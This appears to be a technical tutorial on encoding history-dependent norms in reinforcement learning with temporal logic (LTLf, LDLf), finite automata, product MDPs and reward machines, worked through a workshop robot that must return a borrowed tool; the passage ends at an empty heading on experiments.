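# History-Dependent Norms in Reinforcement Learning: Reward Machines and Product Automata

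## What is a history-dependent norm, and why can ordinary reinforcement learning not follow it?

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026) point out in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* that the agent often learns behaviour that breaks human norms because it prioritises high reward over everything else. A norm here is a rule from law, ethics or custom about how an agent ought to behave, such as stopping at a red light, helping an injured person, or staying in the right-hand lane when not passing. One line of research, combining machine learning, logic and legal theory, tries to build such rules into the reward.

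A history-dependent norm is one for which the present situation does not settle whether the agent is complying. Some norms are not like this; a lit welding torch in a paint room is a breach whatever came before it. But many are, and *Characterising Deadlines in Temporal Modal Defeasible Logic* (Governatori, Hulstijn and colleagues, 2007) gives everyday examples: a customer must pay within 30 days of receiving an invoice, or must keep a positive balance for 30 days after opening an account. Whether a negative balance today breaks the second rule depends on when the account was opened. The standard model of reinforcement learning does not account for this history.

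### An agent without a memory

That standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, transition probabilities Pr(s, a, s′) and a reward function R(s, a, s′). Pr(s, a, s′) is the chance of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that the transition probabilities and rewards depend on the current state, the action and the next state, not on anything that happened earlier.

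A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Its quality is the total reward it can expect, with later rewards counting for less:

G = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

Here R₀ is the reward of the first step, R₁ that of the next, and so on. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives three steps from now is worth 7.29 today. Discounting keeps the sum finite when the process never ends. It isn't needed for this purpose if every run stops after a fixed number of steps, and *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (2026), a study of agents trained on temporal-logic rewards, doesn't use it. The technical name for G is the return, but this section calls it the "total reward" to avoid confusion with the example below, which is about returning a tool.

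An MDP that runs indefinitely always has an optimal policy that is memoryless, meaning that it picks each action from the current state alone. Brafman, De Giacomo and Patrizi (2017), in *Specifying Non-Markovian Rewards in MDPs Using LDL on Finite Traces*, recall this standard result and add that nearly all solution methods rely on the Markov property behind it. Q-learning, the most common method in work on norms, keeps a table with one estimate of future reward for each pair of state and action, so two histories that lead to the same state share one row of the table.

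Suppose a robot works in a workshop with five rooms: a tool store, a workbench, a paint room, a loading bay and a charging room. Each action takes one hour, and the workshop closes after eight hours. The environment state records only the room and the hour, so there are 5 × 8 = 40 states. The robot can work, wait, or move to any other room, but sometimes a trolley blocks the corridor and the robot stays where it was. In the tool store, it can also borrow or return the workshop's only tool; returning has no effect if the robot doesn't have the tool. The only norm is that if the robot borrows the tool, it must return it before closing.

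| Hour | Room | Action on a day when the robot complies | Action on a day when it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Charging room | go to tool store | go to tool store |
| 2 | Tool store | borrow | borrow |
| 3 | Tool store | go to workbench | go to workbench |
| 4 | Workbench | work | work |
| 5 | Workbench | go to tool store | go to tool store |
| 6 | Tool store | return | wait |
| 7 | Tool store | go to charging room | go to charging room |
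| 8 | Charging room | wait | wait |

The two days pass through the same states hour by hour, so any reward that depends only on states is identical for both.

A designer might reply that the days do differ in one action, at hour six, and that an ordinary reward function can pay for actions. But this does not rescue it. Suppose the aim is a fine of 10 for borrowing without returning, and no fine otherwise. Consider four days that follow the route in the table and differ only in whether the robot borrows or waits at hour two and whether it returns or waits at hour six. In an MDP each day's total is one term for the hour-two action, plus one term for the hour-six action, plus a remainder that all four days share. It follows that

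total(borrow, return) + total(wait, wait) = total(borrow, wait) + total(wait, return),

because both sides add up the same terms. The norm calls for fines of 0 + 0 on the left and 10 + 0 on the right. No reward function on states and actions can deliver that, with or without discounting. A bonus for the action "return" would come close, but the robot could also earn it by handing back a tool it never took.

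Memoryless policies have the same problem even if somebody else levies the fine correctly. At hour seven, the robot is in the tool store and has its last chance to comply. It can perform "return" or spend the hour on a job worth 2. On some days it got through the corridor early and borrowed the tool, and on others the trolley delayed it and it borrowed nothing. The state is the same in both cases, so a memoryless policy that always takes the same action in a given state can't distinguish them. If the robot has the tool on a share p of these days, then (leaving discounting aside) the job brings 2 − 10p on average and "return" brings 0. When p is above 0.2, the policy does best by always performing "return", which wastes an hour on days when the robot hasn't borrowed the tool. When p is below 0.2, it does best by always taking the job, so the robot breaks the norm every time it has borrowed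 the tool.

So a memoryless robot can comply, for instance by never borrowing anything, but it cannot return a tool on exactly the days when it owes one.

### Labels, traces and temporal logic

The norm is about borrowing, while the state describes grid positions and clock readings. A labelling function connects the two by determining which norm-relevant facts are true at each step. In many definitions it depends only on the state. *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2025) defines it on pairs of state and action, and the workshop needs this version because borrowing and returning are things the robot does. The labels that matter here are *borrow*, *return* and *closing*, where *closing* is true at hour eight.

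A trace is the sequence of labels that a course of behaviour produces. On the day the robot complies, the trace has *borrow* at step two, *return* at step six and *closing* at step eight, and none of the three is true at any other step. On the day it does not comply, step six is also empty, so the traces differ even though the states did not.

Labels are also the only way a temporal-logic formula can refer to events in the MDP, as *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* stresses. If the robot slips the tool into a drawer and the labelling function records *return*, every formula will be evaluated as if the tool had been returned. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler concede that a ready-made labelling function would be a strong assumption in many real problems. They suggest that a separate technique, such as object detection in camera images, could supply it, which keeps recognising facts separate from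 complying with norms.

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is the usual language for statements about traces. Amir Pnueli proposed it in 1977 for reasoning about computer programs. It adds operators for time to propositional logic, which uses ¬ for "not", ∧ for "and" and → for "if … then".

| Operator | True at a step when | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ○φ (next) | φ is true at the following step | ○closing: the workshop closes in an hour |
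| φ U ψ (until) | ψ is true now or later, and φ is true at every step before that | ¬return U closing: closing comes, and no return comes before it |
| ◇φ (eventually) | φ is true now or at some later step | ◇return: a return takes place sooner or later |
| □φ (always) | φ is true now and at every later step | □¬paint: the robot never enters the paint room |
| φ R ψ (release) | ψ stays true up to and including the step at which φ becomes true, or throughout if φ never does | return R ¬closing: closing does not come before a return has taken place |

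LTL is interpreted over infinite traces. Its variant LTLf has the same operators but interprets them over finite traces, which suits a robot whose day ends at hour eight. The last step of a finite trace has no successor, so ○φ is false there for every φ. As De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues (2019) note in *Foundations for Restraining Bolts*, "not next φ" and "next not φ" are therefore no longer equivalent. (A restraining bolt is a set of temporal-logic formulas with rewards attached, which a designer adds to an agent's own reward.) Combinations of operators can also change meaning. Over an infinite trace, □◇return means that the robot keeps returning things forever, but over a finite trace it is true exactly when *return* is true at the last step. Even ◇return alone can stay undecided indefinitely on an infinite trace, while the end of the day settles it on a finite one.

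### Three kinds of obligation

Norms that involve time fall into a few recurring types. Governatori and colleagues separated obligations to achieve something by a deadline from obligations to maintain something until a deadline, and later work added punctual obligations, which must be met immediately. According to *ICT Support for Regulatory Compliance of Business Processes* (2014), a punctual obligation is in force at a single task in a trace, while the other two are in force over an unbroken series of tasks.

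*Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) gives two formulas for each norm. The compliance specification is true of a trace when the agent has complied, and the violation specification, its negation, becomes true when the agent breaks the norm. In these formulas, B stands for the trigger, A for what the norm requires and D for the deadline.

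A **punctual** norm requires A whenever B holds. Its violation specification is ◇(B ∧ ¬A), which means that at some step B holds and A does not. For a ban on welding in the paint room, B is being in the paint room and A is not welding, so the specification becomes ◇(paint ∧ weld). An ordinary reward function can punish this violation because it can be detected from a single step.

A **maintenance norm** requires A to stay true from the trigger B until the deadline D. Prohibitions often take this form. The violation specification is ◇(B ∧ (¬D U ¬A)), which means that after the trigger, A fails at some step and the deadline has not passed before then. For example, if a robot that has borrowed the tool must stay out of the loading bay until closing, the formula is ◇(borrow ∧ (¬closing U bay)). Whether a visit to the loading bay at hour five breaks the norm depends on whether the robot borrowed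 the tool at hour two. Read strictly, the norm also covers the deadline step, so if closing is at hour eight, a robot in the loading bay at that hour has broken it too.

**Achievement: make A true after B and before D.** The violation specification is ◇(B ∧ (¬A U D)): after the trigger, the deadline arrives and A has not been true in the meantime. For the borrowed tool this is

◇(borrow ∧ (¬return U closing)).

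The formula is false for the compliant day in the table and true for the other. It also resolves some borderline cases that the English sentence leaves open. Under the formula, a return at hour eight is too late, and a robot that borrows the tool at hour eight violates the norm immediately.

Some obligations continue after a missed deadline, while others lapse. An overdue invoice must still be paid, but there is no point in delivering a wedding cake after the wedding. Governatori and colleagues therefore treat persistence after the deadline as a separate feature of a norm, alongside whether it carries a sanction. The achievement formula marks the breach in the same way in both cases, so a designer who still wants the tool back the next morning has to add another norm. The formulas describe only the conditions of a breach, and Neufeld and colleagues do not offer them as translations of "ought".

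### Rewards that depend on the history

Once a formula can pick out the bad traces, the obvious step is to attach the fine to the formula. The result is no longer an MDP but a non-Markovian reward decision process, or NMRDP. Its states, actions and transition probabilities are those of an MDP, but its reward function takes in the whole sequence of states and actions so far:

R̄ : (S × A)* → ℝ,

where (S × A)* is the set of all finite sequences of state–action pairs. A non-Markovian reward is one that depends on this history and that nobody could compute from the current state, action and next state. The dynamics can depend on history as well, a possibility that *DeepDFA* (2026), a paper on building temporal logic into neural networks, separates from the case of rewards. In the workshop only the reward does: the corridor is no more likely to be blocked for a robot that owes a tool.

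Definitions of history differ. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes* (2025) defines the reward over sequences of states. That is not enough for the borrowed tool example, because the two days in the table share every state. Either the history or the state has to include the actions.

Nobody can write out R̄ as a table, because the number of possible histories has no limit. Even in the workshop, where a day lasts eight hours, there are 5⁸ = 390,625 sequences of rooms, not counting actions. In practice, one writes R̄ as a short list of pairs (φᵢ, rᵢ), each a formula and a number. After every step, the agent receives the sum of the rᵢ whose formulas are true of the trace so far. The workshop norm needs one pair, the achievement formula above with the number −10. The formula first becomes true at closing, when the day is over, so the robot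 receives the −10 only once.

The idea goes back to *Rewarding Behaviors* (1996), in which Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove wanted to reward behaviour that extends over time. *Do It for HER* (2026), on rewards in a richer temporal logic, still credits them with the definition. Their formulas described the past. Their follow-up, *Structured Solution Methods for Non-Markovian Decision Processes* (1997), set out the logic, which has operators such as "previously", "once" and "since" in place of "next", "eventually" and "until", and used it to reward an agent for reaching a goal within k steps of a request. Brafman and colleagues moved to forward-looking logics over finite traces, with examples much like the borrowed tool, such as a robot that brings coffee only after a request or enters a restricted area only after obtaining permission.

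De Giacomo and colleagues explain that standard algorithms such as Q-learning do not apply directly to an NMRDP because they expect rewards for state–action pairs, whereas an NMRDP assigns rewards to traces. One could put the entire past into the state, but the state space would then grow with every step. Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove saw that the reward required far less information. Judging the robot at closing, for example, requires knowing only whether it still owes a tool. Their 1996 algorithm converted a process with temporal-logic rewards into an equivalent MDP whose states carried the relevant part of the history.

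## How is a temporal-logic norm turned into an automaton and joined to the decision process?

A machine with a few states can track whether the robot still has to return the tool. The usual choice is a deterministic finite automaton (DFA), which has a finite set of states Q, an initial state q₀, a set F of final states, and a transition function δ that gives the next state for every state and label. The propositions *borrow*, *return* and *closing* give 2³ = 8 possible labels. The automaton accepts a trace if it is in a final state after reading the last label, and it matches a formula if it accepts exactly the traces that satisfy the formula.

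### The automaton for the borrowed tool

The violation specification for the workshop is ◇(borrow ∧ (¬return U closing)). Its automaton has three states: *nothing owed* (the initial state), *tool owed*, and *violated* (the only final state). Because the formula describes a breach, the automaton accepts the traces of days on which the robot broke the norm.

| Current state | Label at this step | Next state |
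|---|---|---|
| nothing owed | *borrow* and *closing*, with or without *return* | violated |
| nothing owed | *borrow* only | tool owed |
| nothing owed | any other label | nothing owed |
| tool owed | *closing*, with or without anything else | violated |
| tool owed | *return* without *closing* | nothing owed |
| tool owed | neither *return* nor *closing* | tool owed |
| violated | any label | violated |

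The seven rows cover all 24 combinations of state and label. Some of these never arise in the workshop, where the robot cannot borrow and return within the same hour, but δ must still be defined for them.

If the tool comes back at the very step of closing, the label contains both *return* and *closing*, and the automaton moves from *tool owed* to *violated*. Under the definition of "until" that De Giacomo and Vardi (2013) give in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, ¬return has to be true only at the steps before closing, so a return at hour eight makes no difference. A designer who wants to accept a return at the last minute can write

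◇(borrow ∧ (¬return U (closing ∧ ¬return)))

instead. This changes the next state for three of the 24 combinations, and only one of the three can occur in the workshop: *return* and *closing* together while the robot owes the tool.

No transition leads out of the state *violated*, because later events cannot undo the breach. Neufeld and colleagues reset the automaton after each breach when the process continues and the designer wants to count further ones.

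### From formula to automaton

Software can do this translation for any LTLf formula. It relies on the fact that each temporal operator splits into a condition on the current step and a condition on the rest of the trace:

- φ U ψ is true now if ψ is true now, or if φ is true now and φ U ψ is true at the next step.
- ◇φ is true now if φ is true now, or if ◇φ is true at the next step.

*LTLf/LDLf Non-Markovian Rewards* (Brafman, De Giacomo and Patrizi, 2018) gives an algorithm that applies such rules one label at a time and keeps only the formulas that the rest of the trace must still satisfy. Each state of the resulting automaton is a set of these formulas. If the set is empty, the original formula is true however the trace continues.

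In the workshop norm, V stands for the whole formula and W for the part ¬return U closing. At the start, V still has to be satisfied. If the first label is *borrow* alone, V can come true in two ways. Either this borrowing goes unreturned, in which case W must be true from the next step on, or some later borrowing does, in which case V must be true from the next step on. The state {V} therefore has two successors for the same label, {W} and {V}. An automaton of this kind is nondeterministic (an NFA), and it accepts a trace if at least one of its possible runs ends in a final state.

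An agent needs one definite state at each step, so the subset construction then makes the automaton deterministic by tracking the collection of all NFA states that the trace so far could have led to. Before any borrowing, the collection contains only {V}, and the deterministic state is *nothing owed*. After a borrowing, it contains {V} and {W}, and the state is *tool owed*. A return removes {W} because ¬return has failed. Closing turns {W} into the empty set, which stays in the collection from then on, and the state remains *violated*.

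The procedure, followed literally, yields five states because three different collections include the empty set. All three accept every continuation of the trace. Minimisation, a standard algorithm that merges states that accept the same continuations, combines them into one and leaves the three states in the table.

### The product MDP

Suppose there are m norms, with formulas φ₁, …, φₘ, rewards r₁, …, rₘ (negative for fines) and automata with state sets Q₁, …, Qₘ. The product MDP, which many papers call the extended MDP, runs these automata alongside the robot. It has the same actions as the original process, and the rest of its definition is as follows.

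**States.** S′ = Q₁ × … × Qₘ × S. Each state pairs an environment state with the current state of every automaton.

The transition probability Pr′((q₁, …, qₘ, s), a, (q₁′, …, qₘ′, s′)) equals Pr(s, a, s′) if qᵢ′ = δᵢ(qᵢ, L(s, a)) for every i, and 0 otherwise. The labelling function L assigns the label L(s, a) to taking action a in state s.

**Rewards.** R′ = R(s, a, s′) + the sum of rᵢ over all norms i for which δᵢ(qᵢ, L(s, a)) is in Fᵢ.

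Only the environment's transitions are therefore random, with the same probabilities as before, and each automaton changes state deterministically according to its own transition table. A reward machine, the subject of the next section, attaches rewards to the automaton's own transitions.

The table below shows the run through the product for the day in the previous section when the robot keeps the tool. The last column shows only the reward from the norm.

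| Hour | Product state | Action | Label | Next norm state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (nothing owed, charging room, 1) | go to tool store | none | nothing owed | 0 |
| 2 | (nothing owed, tool store, 2) | borrow | *borrow* | tool owed | 0 |
| 3–5 | (tool owed, …) | trip to the workbench and back | none | tool owed | 0 |
| 6 | (tool owed, tool store, 6) | wait | none | tool owed | 0 |
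| 7 | (tool owed, tool store, 7) | go to charging room | none | tool owed | 0 |
| 8 | (tool owed, charging room, 8) | wait | *closing* | violated | −10 |

On the day the robot complies, it performs "return" at hour six and begins hour seven in (nothing owed, tool store, 7). The two days pass through identical states in the original MDP but reach different states in the product, and the fine of 10 depends only on the current product state and the action.

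This also solves the problem at hour seven, when the robot is in the tool store and can either return the tool or do a job worth 2. A memoryless policy on the product can choose "return" in the state with *tool owed* and the job in the state with *nothing owed*. If the robot has the tool on a fraction p of these days, this policy earns 2(1 − p) on average. With p = 0.2 it earns 1.6, whereas the best fixed choice on the original states earns 0.

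Published definitions differ in what the automaton reads. Brafman and colleagues use the current state, with an extra proposition for each action, while De Giacomo and colleagues use the state the action leads to. Either convention works, but mixing them can cause errors. A programmer who took *return* from the current action and *closing* from the next state would put both in the label for hour seven and penalize the robot for returning on time.

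### Why solving the product is enough

The product would be of little use if its best policy were not also the best policy for the original process with history-dependent rewards (the NMRDP). Bacchus and colleagues supplied the definition of equivalence that rules this out. In the form that Brafman and colleagues use, an MDP is equivalent to an NMRDP if each of its states corresponds to one state of the NMRDP and three conditions are met:

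1. Every state of the NMRDP has a counterpart in which a history can begin. In the product, this is the state paired with the initial states of all the automata.
2. If action a can lead from s₁ to s₂ in the NMRDP, then from each counterpart of s₁ it leads to exactly one counterpart of s₂, with the same probability.
3. Histories that correspond to each other earn the same rewards.

The equivalence theorem of Brafman and colleagues states that the product meets these conditions for any NMRDP whose rewards come from a list of formulas. The proof relies on each automaton having only one possible next state for each current state and label. The environment state, the action and the current automaton states therefore determine the next automaton states, so every history of the NMRDP has exactly one matching history in the product, with the same probability. After that history, automaton i is in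 a final state exactly when φᵢ is true of the trace, so both processes give rᵢ at the same points.

Condition 2 has to hold for each action separately. *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards* (Thiébaux, Gretton and colleagues, 2006) adapts the definition to rewards that depend only on the sequence of states, and requires the same counterpart of s₂ for every action. The workshop would not meet this requirement, because borrowing and waiting at hour two both leave the robot in the tool store at hour three, but borrowing leads to *tool owed* and waiting leads to *nothing owed*.

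A policy ρ′ for the product becomes a policy ρ for the original process by running the automata on the history so far. If the history h ends in state s and takes the automata to q₁(h), …, qₘ(h), then

ρ(h) = ρ′(q₁(h), …, qₘ(h), s).

In the workshop, an agent following ρ might reach the tool store at hour seven and perform "return" if it has borrowed a tool and not returned it since, and otherwise take the job. This policy depends on the history only through the answer to one yes-or-no question. Because matching histories have the same probabilities and rewards, ρ and ρ′ have the same expected total reward. Bacchus and colleagues concluded that if ρ′ is optimal for the equivalent MDP, then ρ is optimal for the NMRDP.

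De Giacomo and colleagues add the converse, that every policy for the NMRDP has an equivalent one for the product. That equivalent policy might depend on the history, but it can't do better than the best memoryless policy, since the product is an ordinary MDP. The robot can therefore do as well by tracking the automata as by remembering everything.

The theorem concerns total reward, so it does not guarantee compliance. If the job at hour seven were worth 12 instead of 2, the optimal policy would take it and incur the fine, in both the product and the original process.

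Nobody has to build the product before training starts. De Giacomo and colleagues show that the agent can learn without knowing the transition probabilities or the formulas. It only needs to observe its own state and the current state of each automaton, so that Q-learning can keep a row for each combination.

### How large the product gets

The workshop has 40 environment states and the automaton has three, so the product has 120. Each further norm multiplies the total by the size of its automaton, so the product grows exponentially with the number of norms. The norm that keeps a robot out of the loading bay after it has borrowed the tool also needs three states (not in force, in force, violated), which brings the total to 360. The ban on welding in the paint room needs two, which brings it to 720. Ten norms with three-state automata would give 40 × 3¹⁰ = 2,361,960 states.

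A single automaton can also be very large. De Giacomo and Vardi (2015), in *Synthesis for LTL and LDL on Finite Traces*, explain that translating a formula into an NFA can take exponential time, and making the NFA deterministic can take time exponential in the size of the NFA. In the worst case, the number of states is doubly exponential in the length of the formula, on the order of 2 to the power 2ⁿ for length n.

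Norms rarely come near this bound. Neufeld and colleagues explain that the automaton's size depends mostly on the number of temporal operators and how deeply they are nested, and that it remains manageable for many if not most norms. For example, the violation specifications for the three types of obligation in the previous section follow fixed patterns with one or two temporal operators, and only the trigger B, the requirement A and the deadline D vary. If B, A and D contain no temporal operators, the automaton only has to check whether each is true at the current step, so making them longer lengthens the conditions on the transitions but adds no states.

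Norms that involve timing need more states. If the robot had to return the tool within 30 steps of borrowing it, the automaton would have to count the steps, and 30 states would replace *tool owed*, for a total of only 32. The number of states can grow exponentially when the timing of many separate events matters. Thiébaux and colleagues give the example of a reward that depends on whether some fact was true exactly k steps ago. This requires remembering whether the fact was true at each of the last k steps, which takes k bits and so 2ᵏ states, or over a billion for k = 30.

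Recent experiments also suggest that translating individual formulas is usually not the bottleneck. *Optimal LTLf Synthesis* (2026) tested four methods for finding strategies that satisfy as many formulas as possible, whatever the environment does. It used 1,145 benchmark problems, each combining between 2 and 50 formulas, with a five-minute time limit on a laptop. Only 30 problems ran out of time while individual formulas were being translated. The methods left between 85 and 140 problems unsolved, so most failures came later, when the automata had to be used together. The benchmarks were synthesis problems rather than collections of norms, but a body of norms also consists of many short formulas that all apply at once.

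### Keeping it small

Brafman and colleagues prove that minimising each automaton separately also makes their combination minimal. No two states of the combination can be merged, because the agent must track which norm a reward belongs to. A designer can therefore add a norm later by attaching one more minimal automaton, without reworking the others.

Their proof covers every conceivable sequence of labels, including those that the environment could never produce. Taking the environment into account can allow more states to be removed. Thiébaux and colleagues discuss a process with four states and two facts, p and q, in which the agent receives a reward whenever q is true and p was true two steps earlier. A simple translation gives eight states, but six are enough, because once p is true without q in this process, q can never become true, so there is no need to record when p was true. But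 finding such reductions requires a pass over the whole environment in advance, which in the worst case takes time exponential in the length of the formulas.

Many product states also never occur. If every day in the workshop starts in the charging room, the robot cannot owe a tool before hour three, and *violated* arises only when the day is over. This leaves one possible state at hour one, five at hour two, six at hour three and ten at each later hour, for a total of 62 out of 120. A learning agent only visits states that can occur, but a planning algorithm that goes through all states has to exclude the others deliberately.

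Planners can build the automata on the fly, one label at a time, but they may not be minimal. Brafman and colleagues find it attractive to minimise the automata in advance, because reward formulas are typically much smaller than the environment. For synthesis, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2025) report in *A Compositional Framework for On-the-Fly LTLf Synthesis* that neither approach is better in all cases, and they combine the two.

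Another way to reduce computation is to write the norm about the past. A past-tense version of the workshop norm describes the breach as "it is closing time, and there has been no return since the tool was borrowed". *Pure-past Linear Temporal and Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo et al., 2020) shows that computing the DFA then takes exponentially less computation in the worst case. The designer has to write the formula in this form from the start, because converting between the past and future versions itself takes a lot of computation.

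All of this assumes that traces are finite. Norms over infinite traces need other kinds of automata, although *Solving MDPs with LTLf+ and PPLTL+ Temporal Objectives* (2025) and *Infinite Trace Objectives with Finite Trace Techniques* (2026) also build those from minimised DFAs.

### What LDLf adds

Some norms have a small automaton but no LTLf formula. Suppose the robot must inspect the tool on every second borrowing. An automaton can check this with three states, one for an even number of borrowings so far, one for an odd number, and one for a violation. But LTLf cannot express the difference between even and odd. De Giacomo and Vardi give the simplest case, the property that a trace has even length, and introduce linear dynamic logic on finite traces (LDLf), which can express such properties.

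LDLf puts regular expressions inside the temporal operators. In a regular expression, a semicolon means "and then", a plus sign means "or", and a star means "any number of times, including none". The formula ⟨ρ⟩φ is true if some stretch of the trace, starting now, matches the expression ρ and leads to a point where φ is true. The formula [ρ]φ requires φ after every such stretch. A question mark tests a condition without moving forward in the trace, so φ U ψ becomes ⟨(φ?; true)∗⟩ψ: check φ and move on one step, as often as necessary, until ψ is true. The violation specification for the inspection norm is

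⟨(¬borrow∗; borrow; ¬borrow∗; borrow)∗; ¬borrow∗; borrow; ¬borrow∗; (borrow ∧ ¬inspect)⟩tt,

where tt is a formula that is always true. The starred bracket skips over borrowings two at a time, and the remainder finds a pair whose second borrowing took place without an inspection.

LDLf can express any property of finite traces that a finite automaton can check. Any LTLf formula translates into LDLf in linear time, and building an automaton from an LDLf formula has no higher worst-case complexity than building one from an LTLf formula.

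Even when LTLf can express a norm, LDLf can be easier to read. Brafman and colleagues describe a physician who should repeatedly check a patient (a) and then update the record (b), and who should upload the records to a server (c) from time to time and always at the end. In LDLf this is ⟨((a; b)∗; c)∗⟩end, where *end* is true once the trace is over. The LTLf version is a conjunction of five formulas, and it is correct only if no two of a, b and c can happen at once. The same paper gives a formula for a robot that needs a new permission each time it enters a restricted area, and shows how to write "if" and "while" instructions as LDLf formulas. Procedures in law and medicine often have this step-by-step form.

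LDLf still cannot express some norms, because a finite automaton has a fixed amount of memory. Thiébaux and colleagues give the example of rewarding an agent for taking as many steps left as right. In a workshop with an unlimited stock of identical tools, "return as many as you borrowed" would be such a norm, since the number of tools owed could exceed any limit. With a stock of n tools, the automaton needs n + 2 states, one for each number owed from 0 to n and one for *violated*.

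## What is a reward machine, and how does an agent learn with one?

The product MDP keeps an automaton for each formula and a separate list of rewards. A reward machine combines the two. It is a finite-state machine that reads labels and outputs rewards. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, define it by five components:

- a finite set U of machine states
- an initial state u₀
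- a set F of terminal states, which end the episode (one run of the process, such as a day in the workshop)
- a function δᵤ that gives the next machine state for each machine state and label
- a function δᵣ that assigns to each machine state an ordinary reward function on s, a and s′.

In a *simple* reward machine, δᵣ takes a machine state and a label and returns a single number. Every simple machine can be rewritten as a general one, because the labelling function determines the label from s, a and s′.

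In the borrowed-tool example, U contains *nothing owed* and *tool owed*, and F contains *violated*. The transitions are the same as in the automaton of the previous section. Every transition into *violated* outputs −10, and all others output 0.

A reward machine differs most from an ordinary automaton when a norm calls for several reward amounts. Hyde and Santos (2024), in *Detecting Hidden Triggers*, point out that an ordinary automaton only accepts or rejects, so complex rewards require several automata. Suppose the workshop also charges a rental fee of 1 for each further hour the robot keeps the tool. With formulas, the fee needs a second formula and a second automaton. In the reward machine, it is a −1 on the transition from *tool owed* to itself. The general machine can also change the reward for ordinary work, so that an hour at the workbench earns 3 in the state *tool owed* and 1 in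 *nothing owed*. But a learning agent receives both the fee and the fine as negative numbers, and nothing in the reward marks one as a price and the other as a penalty.

### Q-learning on the product

The simplest way to learn is to run Q-learning on the product, with an estimate q(s, u, a) for each environment state s, machine state u and action a. After each step the agent makes the update

q(s, u, a) ← q(s, u, a) + α[r + γ max q(s′, u′, a′) − q(s, u, a)],

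where the maximum is over the next action a′. The learning rate α determines how far the old estimate moves towards the new evidence. If the episode has ended, the term with the maximum drops out. To keep exploring, the agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate but sometimes picks one at random.

This converges to an optimal policy if the agent tries every action in every pair of states infinitely often. It can be slow, because the robot learns about *tool owed* only on days when it owes a tool. Someone wrote the machine, however, so its transitions are known. Toro Icarte and colleagues argue that hiding these transitions from the agent wastes information, and propose three ways for the agent to use them.

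### Replaying each step for every machine state

The first method is called counterfactual experiences for reward machines (CRM). After each real step from s to s′, the agent works out what reward and next machine state the same step would have produced from every other machine state. It then learns from all of these versions.

Suppose the robot is in the tool store at hour seven and owes nothing. It takes the job worth 2, which keeps it in the tool store until hour eight. Let α = 0.5 and γ = 1, and let both estimates for the job start at 0. The robot has learned from earlier training that hour eight is worth 0 if it owes nothing and −10 if it owes the tool, because by then it is too late to return the tool.

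| Machine state | Reward for the job | Best value at hour eight | New estimate for the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing owed (real) | 2 | 0 | 0 + 0.5 × (2 + 0 − 0) = 1 |
| tool owed (replayed) | 2 | −10 | 0 + 0.5 × (2 − 10 − 0) = −4 |

Further updates bring the two estimates towards 2 and −8. Since "return" is worth 0 in both machine states, the robot learns to take the job when it owes nothing and to return the tool when it owes one. It can learn this on days when it has borrowed nothing. The −10 at hour eight can also come from replayed steps, so the robot can learn the penalty for a violation without committing one.

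The replay is valid because the probability of reaching s′ does not depend on the machine state. If carrying the tool slowed the robot down, it would learn the wrong probabilities from replayed steps, and the designer would have to add the tool to the environment state. The method also requires an off-policy algorithm, which can learn from steps that its current policy would not have taken. Q-learning is one, and Toro Icarte and colleagues prove that it still converges to an optimal policy with the replayed steps. Their original 2018 version, QRM, keeps a separate table or neural network for each machine state. With tables, the two versions perform identical updates.

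### Learning one transition at a time

The second method, hierarchical reinforcement learning for reward machines (HRM), divides the problem into options. An option is a policy trained to cause one transition of the machine, and it stops when the machine state changes. It receives the usual reward, plus a bonus if the intended transition occurs, and the designer can add a penalty for a different transition. A higher-level policy chooses which option to follow next. All options learn from every step.

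This often gives good behaviour quickly, but it can settle on a worse policy. Toro Icarte and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to fetch coffee from one of two machines and take it to an office. Going to the nearer machine makes the whole trip longer. The option for getting coffee ends when the robot has the coffee, so its training ignores the rest of the trip. With discounting, an earlier bonus is worth more, so the option learns to go to the nearer machine. The higher-level policy can't correct this because it only chooses among options.

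Applied literally to norms, the method would also train options for violating them. The machine for the borrowed tool has a transition from *tool owed* to *violated*, so the agent would learn an option for keeping the tool until closing. In their experiments, Toro Icarte and colleagues left out options that lead to bad terminal states, and a designer working with norms would have to do the same.

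### Reward shaping

The third method adds intermediate rewards. The designer gives each machine state u a number Φ(u), called its potential, and adds

γΦ(u′) − Φ(u)

to the reward of every step from u to u′. Andrew Ng and colleagues showed in 1999 that additions of this form do not change which policies are optimal. Over an episode of T steps, the discounted additions cancel in pairs, leaving γᵀΦ(u_T) − Φ(u₀), where u_T is the last machine state. If the potential is 0 wherever an episode ends, the total addition is −Φ(u₀). This is the same for every policy, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

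In the workshop, shaping can work like a deposit. Let γ = 1, and let *tool owed* have potential −5 and the other two states potential 0. The robot now loses 5 when it borrows the tool and gets the 5 back when it returns it. If it still has the tool at closing, it gets the 5 back but incurs the fine of 10. The totals are still 0 for a day with a return and −10 for a day without one, but the robot now receives feedback when it returns the tool, which can speed up learning.

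Toro Icarte and colleagues compute potentials automatically for simple reward machines. They calculate v(u), the best total reward obtainable from each machine state u if the agent could choose the labels, and set Φ(u) = −v(u). In the coffee task, the robot earns 1 for delivering the coffee, and stepping on a decoration ends the episode with no reward. With γ = 0.9, v is 0.9 before the robot has the coffee and 1 afterwards. With shaping, each step without progress earns 0.09 before the robot has the coffee and 0.1 afterwards, which gives it a reason to get the coffee. Stepping on a decoration also earns 0.9 or 1, because all terminal states must have the same potential. The optimal policy still avoids decorations, but this extra reward could mislead the agent early in training.

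The automatic version doesn't help with the workshop norm. An agent that could choose its labels would never incur the fine, so both values are 0 and all the additions are 0 too. A machine that contains only fines needs potentials set by hand, like the deposit.

### What the experiments found

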